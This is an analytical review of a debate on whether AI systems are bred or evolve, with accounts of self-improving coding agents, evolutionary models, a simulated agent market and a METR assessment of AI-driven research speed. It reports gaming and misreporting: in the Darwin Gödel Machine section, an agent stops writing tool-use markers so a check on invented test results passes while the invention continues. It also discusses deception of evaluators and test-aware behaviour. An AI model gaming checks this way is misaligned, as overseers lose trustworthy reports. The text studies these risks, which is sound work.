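The three had objected that Boudry and Friederich assume a single breeder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and cheaply copy or change it. Hobbyists, customers and rival companies all influence which versions spread, and the three thought this looked more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without a central plan, often without meaning to, and because they wanted different things, they produced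 many kinds of dog. He expects AI users' differing tastes to make a single selfish type less likely.

Boudry's reply works for traits on which tastes differ, but some traits help an AI system last whatever nearly any user prefers. A coding assistant, a companion and a trading program have little in common, yet each will last longer if its user finds it hard to give up. Boudry is right that this would still be selection by people, but farmers also changed crops through selection in ways that nobody had chosen.

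Müller and his co-authors also argued that after a company has selected for obedience, a social media platform may select for the ability to attract attention and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry agrees that this could do harm but compares it to the design of cigarettes, which people make addictive to earn money. He sees nothing to gain from calling the product selfish. He also objects to their suggestion that cannabis plants, which people bred for a stronger drug, might have been controlling the breeders. He has a good point about blame, but a harmful trait can spread whether its success comes from human greed or from natural selection.

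He answered the argument about intelligence most directly. Programmers have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and the programs now far outplay any grandmaster without having become harder to control. In his view, a wish to survive or dominate has to come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of undirected selection. The chess example shows that superior ability in a task does not bring such a wish with it. It provides little evidence about abilities that matter for control, because skill at chess does not help a program copy itself or mislead its testers, whereas skill at writing software or at persuasion might.

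In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) focus on testing. As AI systems grow more complex, people will increasingly have to judge them by their behaviour, or phenotype, because nobody will understand how they work inside. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare disasters. If a system fails badly once in 100,000 uses, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without such a failure. At a million uses a day, it will fail badly about ten times a day.

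Boudry concedes that this is probably true and risky, but says that breeders always worked this way until genetic engineering. The comparison leaves out differences in scale and awareness. A bad litter of puppies harms a few households, while a single model may have millions of users on the day of its release. A dog also does not know that a breeder is judging it, whereas an AI system that could tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. The test would then not show developers how the system behaves in real use.

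Deception therefore matters to both sides. Boudry thinks that apparent deception in language models comes mostly from their skill at continuing a story. A model given a scenario about a treacherous AI will write treacherous things, much as it will declare its love in a romance. Real deception, in his view, serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, and a deployed model gains neither by deceiving. Companies also retrain models that deceive. Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of deception matters less than its effect. Whether it comes from evolution or training, it gives a system influence over people, who might then let it acquire the ability to copy itself with heritable changes.

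Their argument is stronger on this point, since a false answer can do harm without serving any interest of the model's. Boudry also overstates the absence of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and Hendrycks had already noted that such training can reward answers that merely sound right. If users prefer flattering falsehoods, the next version will produce more of them. As Drexler would insist, this selection acts on ways of answering, not on a system trying to survive, but it can still favour deception.

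AI models have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

Their April paper had asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where the Covid-19 pandemic began. Boudry objected that the virus's ancestors had been selected for spreading over an immensely long time, while AI has been domesticated for its whole history. The three answered that they had instead meant that people knew before 2020 how new diseases could jump from animals, and could have regulated the dangers better. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed every route in advance.

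Boudry thinks AI systems are bound to go feral eventually, and he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software. Defenders have never won that race, but no virus has caused a truly catastrophic collapse. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that obedient AI systems could help hunt the feral ones. This is reassuring only if the defenders keep pace, and a system that can rewrite its own attacks may give them less time than ordinary viruses do.

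The two sides are much closer on policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the possible harm is grave. Boudry replies that the rule does not account for the harm of doing without a technology, and cites the campaigns against genetically modified rice and nuclear power. But he accepts an exception where harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, and he supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

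### When a system could start a lineage

A week after the exchange, *PNAS* printed a letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), on how regulators could tell when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh argue that existing rules cover a single model's abilities and intended use, so regulators can miss when a set of AI agents becomes a population that evolves. They propose assessing five properties.

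| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system can start new copies of itself |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist into later versions |
| Variation | The system rewrites itself, or people merge and retrain models |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, sales, survival or success at evasion favour some versions |
| Access to the outside | The system can use browsers, rented computers, robots or an organisation's procedures |

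Developers of powerful agents would have to keep a lineage record of every change to prompts, memories and merged models. They could release an agent only if it could not obtain computers or deploy itself without supervision, they could revoke each version, and tests showed that it would shut down on command even in unfamiliar conditions.

This turns an argument about metaphors into something an inspector can check. However, the list has a weakness because it groups benchmarks and sales with survival and evasion, even though a company that sets a benchmark is acting as a breeder, while success at evading deletion is favored by the environment, as in an ecosystem. Rana and Singh would therefore need to record who sets the criteria, as well as whether any exist.

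### One individual instead of two populations

All these writers treat AI as separate from people, whether it is bred or evolves on its own. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has developed a third view, in which humans and AI join to form one new unit. His view resembles Butler's 1865 description of machines as limbs, while the others argue about Butler's idea of machines as a rival species.

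Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, starts from a puzzle about major transitions. Selection can act on groups only if the groups meet Lewontin's conditions, but a new kind of group has no way to reproduce. Rainey answers that a group's surroundings can make it reproduce at first. For example, bacteria might form mats around the reeds in a pond. The reeds keep the mats apart, and when one mat collapses, cells drift over from another and start a new mat like the one they came from. The mats reproduce because of the pond, although the bacteria have evolved no means of reproducing as mats. Rainey calls such surroundings a scaffold.

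He reports an experiment in which researchers selected among groups of bacteria. They put red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells, where an equal mixture looked yellow. Every two days they picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked wells at random, green took over every well after 35 rounds because green cells grew faster. When they picked the yellowest wells, the mixture survived because selection among groups outweighed selection among cells.

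People could build a similar scaffold for themselves. If every child received an AI system copied from those its parents used, combinations of people and AI would vary between families, reproduce and pass on their traits, so selection could act on people and AI together. Over time the two might depend on each other so much that nobody needed to enforce the rule. Rainey thought governments could arrange this deliberately and worried about who might do so.

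In 2025 Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg brought the idea to a wider audience in *PNAS*. In an extract that Bownds (2025) reposted, they argue that humans and AI could become an "integrated evolutionary individual". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and jobs, and in the growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. In the combined individual, AI would handle information while humans supplied energy and reproduction. Hochberg does not think this would necessarily be a threat, since in many earlier transitions the members lost independence and the result was a stable form of life.

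Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) is less comforting, suggesting that humans could end up like mitochondria. In the merger that produced complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Having created AI would not protect humans, because selection acting on the combined entity does not depend on which part came first.

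Rainey also argues that a central AI system that influences everyone but does not reproduce would only change the conditions under which humans evolve. In Rainey's account, a new individual could arise if AI lineages reproduced and formed partnerships with people, or if children inherited AI from their parents. Neither happens today. A few companies supply most AI systems, so a child's AI resembles the neighbours' about as much as the parents', and a person and their AI do not together meet Lewontin's condition of inheritance. Most of an AI system's features would also change many times before one generation of children grew up.

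Rainey's example of companies is more plausible. Companies compete but rarely have offspring. Nelson and Winter compared a company's routines to genes. If a company stored its routines in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. The copy would be a descendant company, and markets would favour the companies that produced such copies most reliably. Rainey expects these companies to keep the workers who comply with the AI. Selection would then act through hiring rather than births, so it could work much faster than in his scheme for families.

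Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human and an AI could merge into one evolutionary individual without having a single mind, which would need further organisation.

### The facts in dispute

Everyone in this dispute would regard AI systems that copied themselves without supervision as dangerous. Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues differ first over who controls copying now. Boudry considers copying controlled when a person chooses each copy, and by that standard nearly all AI is domesticated. For Müller and colleagues, control requires that someone be able to stop the copying. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so the copying of an open-weight model is controlled by Boudry's standard but not by that of Müller and colleagues.

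They also differ over whether the traits that people select weaken human control. Skill at chess does not, but skill at finding flaws in software or at telling a test from real use could. The effect of these traits is separate from who controls copying, and either could change without the other. A company might keep every copy on its own computers while each version became harder to judge, and an open-weight model might spread to a million computers without being able to resist deletion.

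## Models and experiments on selection among AI systems, 2025 and 2026

The two sides in this dispute relied mostly on comparisons with dogs, antibiotics and chess programs. Other researchers have built small populations of AI systems, or mathematical models of them, to study the effects of selection. In most of this work people set the selection criteria, so it is better evidence about how safe it is to breed AI systems than about what those systems would do if they escaped control.

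### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. The program in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead changes its code first, then tests the change on a set of programming tasks.

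The units that evolve are coding agents. Each consists of a language model, which never changes, and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeated three steps 80 times:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examined the records of its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code, which produced a new agent.
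3. The new agent tried ten programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and tried more tasks.

On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents learned, for example, to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. It solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original program and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one.

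Zhang and colleagues tested which features of the system mattered. When the original agent made every change, progress soon slowed. When they removed the archive, so that each new agent was built from the latest one, a bad change held back all the agents after it. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, much as harmful mutations had preceded the evolution of the hardest function in Avida.

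The machine is a case of breeding rather than natural selection, despite its name. Nobody picked individual agents, but people chose the tests and wrote the rule for choosing parents, which the agents could not change. Variation is also directed, because an agent studies its failures before it changes anything. The agent writes its successor's code but does not reproduce the language model it relies on, and a separate program stores the successor and decides whether it becomes a parent.

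In one experiment, the model sometimes claimed to have run a test when it had not, and Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this. The program added special markers to its records whenever the model really used a tool, and a model that invented a tool's output tended to imitate them, so the check searched the model's text for these markers. After two changes, one agent got a perfect score by no longer recording the markers, although its instructions told it not to alter them. The check then found nothing, but the model went on inventing results. Müller and colleagues had argued that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, and here that happened within two generations of artificial selection. Hiding the checking code from the agents made such cheating rarer but did not prevent it.

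These results concern the program around a model. They would be relevant to how companies make new models only if agents could also rewrite the training process, which Zhang and colleagues left for later because of the cost. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at improving itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), work on a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, identified a mismatch between these two abilities. That system guides evolution by how well an agent's descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyperagents* (2026) describes another successor, in which agents can rewrite the procedure that produces the next agent.

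### Whether fitness still rises

A mathematical theory published in April 2026 also centers on an agent's descendants. It starts from a classical result in biology, where a type's fitness is the number of copies it leaves. In 1930 Ronald Fisher showed that if offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness never falls. It rises in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its average, which follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself. If half of a population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5. In the next generation, a quarter of the population leaves one copy each and three-quarters leave three, for an average of 2.5.

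Mutation removes this guarantee. Most mutations are harmful, so a population settles where selection and mutation balance. A moderately fit type whose mutants do almost as well can then replace a fitter type whose mutants mostly fail.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible programs. Each program has fixed chances of producing each of its possible successors, and no line returns to an earlier design. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which makes this a breeder scenario with very large, directed variations.

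Average fitness need not rise on such a tree. If every program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness falls because there are no alternatives to select from. Long-run success depends on the average growth of a program's line, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1.5 and its descendants have 2. After one generation A's line is twice as large as B's, so selecting on that generation alone would favor A. The lines are equal after two generations, and B's is twice as large after three and keeps doubling.

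Harris recovers a version of the classical result by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance, say 5 per cent, of producing a "locked" copy, which is as fit as the original and only ever copies itself. A good design then survives even if its other successors fail, and average fitness approaches the highest level that any line can reach. If each program is only guaranteed some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can keep rising and falling. If fitness has no limit, useless programs can keep reappearing as a large share of the population.

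The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine serves a similar purpose to the locked copies. A company would not meet the condition just by storing its old models, because the unchanged versions would also have to compete with new ones for computing power on the same terms.

### When breeding favours deception

Harris then supposes that a program gains computing power both by being capable and by misleading the people who judge it. The two contributions are added together, and a program's skill at one does not affect its successors' skill at the other. If capability can contribute at most 10 units and deception at most 3, the highest possible fitness is 13, which only a program with the maximum of both can reach. Under the same two assumptions, the population therefore ends up as capable and as deceptive as it can be.

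Harris's model weakens Boudry and Friederich's case that selfish traits will not appear by themselves while people choose which systems to copy and prefer obedient ones. In the model, people control all the copying and no program has a wish to survive, yet deception spreads because people reward a good impression as well as good work. But if evaluators catch deception often enough and give deceptive programs less computing power, selection works against it.

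Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgment. That would remove the reward for fooling people, but Harris accepts that programs could still exploit the test. The agent that stopped recording markers exploited its test even though no human scored it.

The model's fit to real AI development depends on whether people rate deceptive systems higher than equally capable honest ones, which researchers could measure. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any reaction by those systems to how people select them. Its tree does not allow separate lines to merge, although engineers constantly combine designs from different sources.

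### A market that selected for wrong answers

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful evolution in an experiment where deception was impossible. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question.

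Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent broke even at 80 per cent accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens an answer in the second. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The same language model did the rewriting, and its only instruction was to vary the prompt. Agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done.

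In a third, neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. They ran each condition ten times.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

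The charge for tokens made answers shorter, but it also destroyed accuracy, which was neither rewarded nor penalized. A language model is much more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps. Prompts that told it to answer without them saved money, so they spread, and the errors spread with them. One late prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

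The rewriting did not cause this collapse, since accuracy tended to rise in the neutral runs. Answers grew longer in the market with fines, but not reliably longer than in the neutral runs, so the rewriting may have caused the increase.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish systems that Hendrycks predicted, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. The experiment is good evidence that pricing one trait can ruin another, but weaker evidence about actual markets, because its customers kept paying full price for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that such agents would do worse wherever buyers check the work, and expect the danger to be in markets where buyers cannot or do not. The next step would be to test other models and tasks, and markets that price both accuracy and tokens. Records of which prompts companies keep and copy would also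 help, since people who write prompts can recognize that an instruction like "Do not write a single word" is bad for a calculator.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

The agents in the market could not learn, so their population improved or got worse only when agents were replaced. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare this kind of change with two faster kinds.

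| Kind of adaptation | How a population changes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behaviour stays fixed, and better-adapted lines grow faster | A company runs more copies of whichever existing agent does best |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, and descendants inherit what they learned | Developers build a new model on improvements that the last one learned |
| Agent-directed | Individuals also produce variants of themselves, keep the best and decide how many to try | An agent decides how many changed versions of its code to test |

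By this definition the Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly agent-directed, because people fixed the number of offspring. Lo and Zhao's example of large-scale search is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 the company announced that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, had solved a famous problem about these equations in about 88 hours. They spent another 17 hours on a computer-checked proof. In this case the proof evolved, but the agents did not.

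In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual chooses one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A line grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members taking each action matches how often that action succeeds. The environment then changes, so that the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 40. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a line suited to the new conditions. Lo and Zhao ask how many generations the population needs to recover nearly all the growth it has lost.

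| Lost growth still remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow because the suited line is so rare at first that, although it outgrows the rest by about 8 per cent a generation, it needs about 114 generations to make up half of the population. In the Lamarckian case, adaptation does not have to wait for the other line to be replaced, because that line closes a tenth of the remaining gap in its behaviour each generation. After 22 generations, about a tenth of the original gap is left. The lost growth depends roughly on the square of the gap, so it has fallen to about 1 per cent of its initial level.

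The ranking depends on how well individuals learn. If they closed only a hundredth of the gap in each generation, Lamarckian adaptation would need 223 generations to reduce the gap to 1 per cent, more than Darwinian adaptation would. The advantage of agent-directed adaptation also depends on the generous assumption that every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance is uncertain, whereas the coding agents often did worse than their parents. Each variant can also close at most half of the gap, so extra variants soon add little.

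Lo and Zhao then give the agent a faulty evaluator, which favours the wrong behaviour. The agent approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and its score improves throughout. Trying more variants gets it there sooner. Only competition from a line that was correct from the start can correct the population, and this can take a very long time if the error is small. If the evaluator's target is 55 per cent instead of 60, the correct line has an advantage of about 0.5 per cent a generation by Lo and Zhao's formula, and needs nearly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. Real AI development might not contain a correct line, in which case people would have to find the error themselves.

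### AI's part in building its successors

How soon such models become relevant depends on how much AI research AI systems already do. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a July note for METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have risen as much. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

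In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark measure gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

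METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in progress. If the pace has doubled, without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Anthropic had been more reserved in public, saying in an August report that its research was significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already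 crossed it.

These figures measure how fast Anthropic's models improve, but only on tasks with clear answers, where a faulty evaluator is easiest to spot. They give little indication of whether the company's tests would detect a model drifting towards the wrong behaviour, which is the danger in Harris's model and in Lo and Zhao's. Putting real numbers into either model would require knowing how many candidate changes AI systems propose, how much the best ones help and how often a change that passes the tests turns out to be harmful. Outsiders are unlikely to learn this soon, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.
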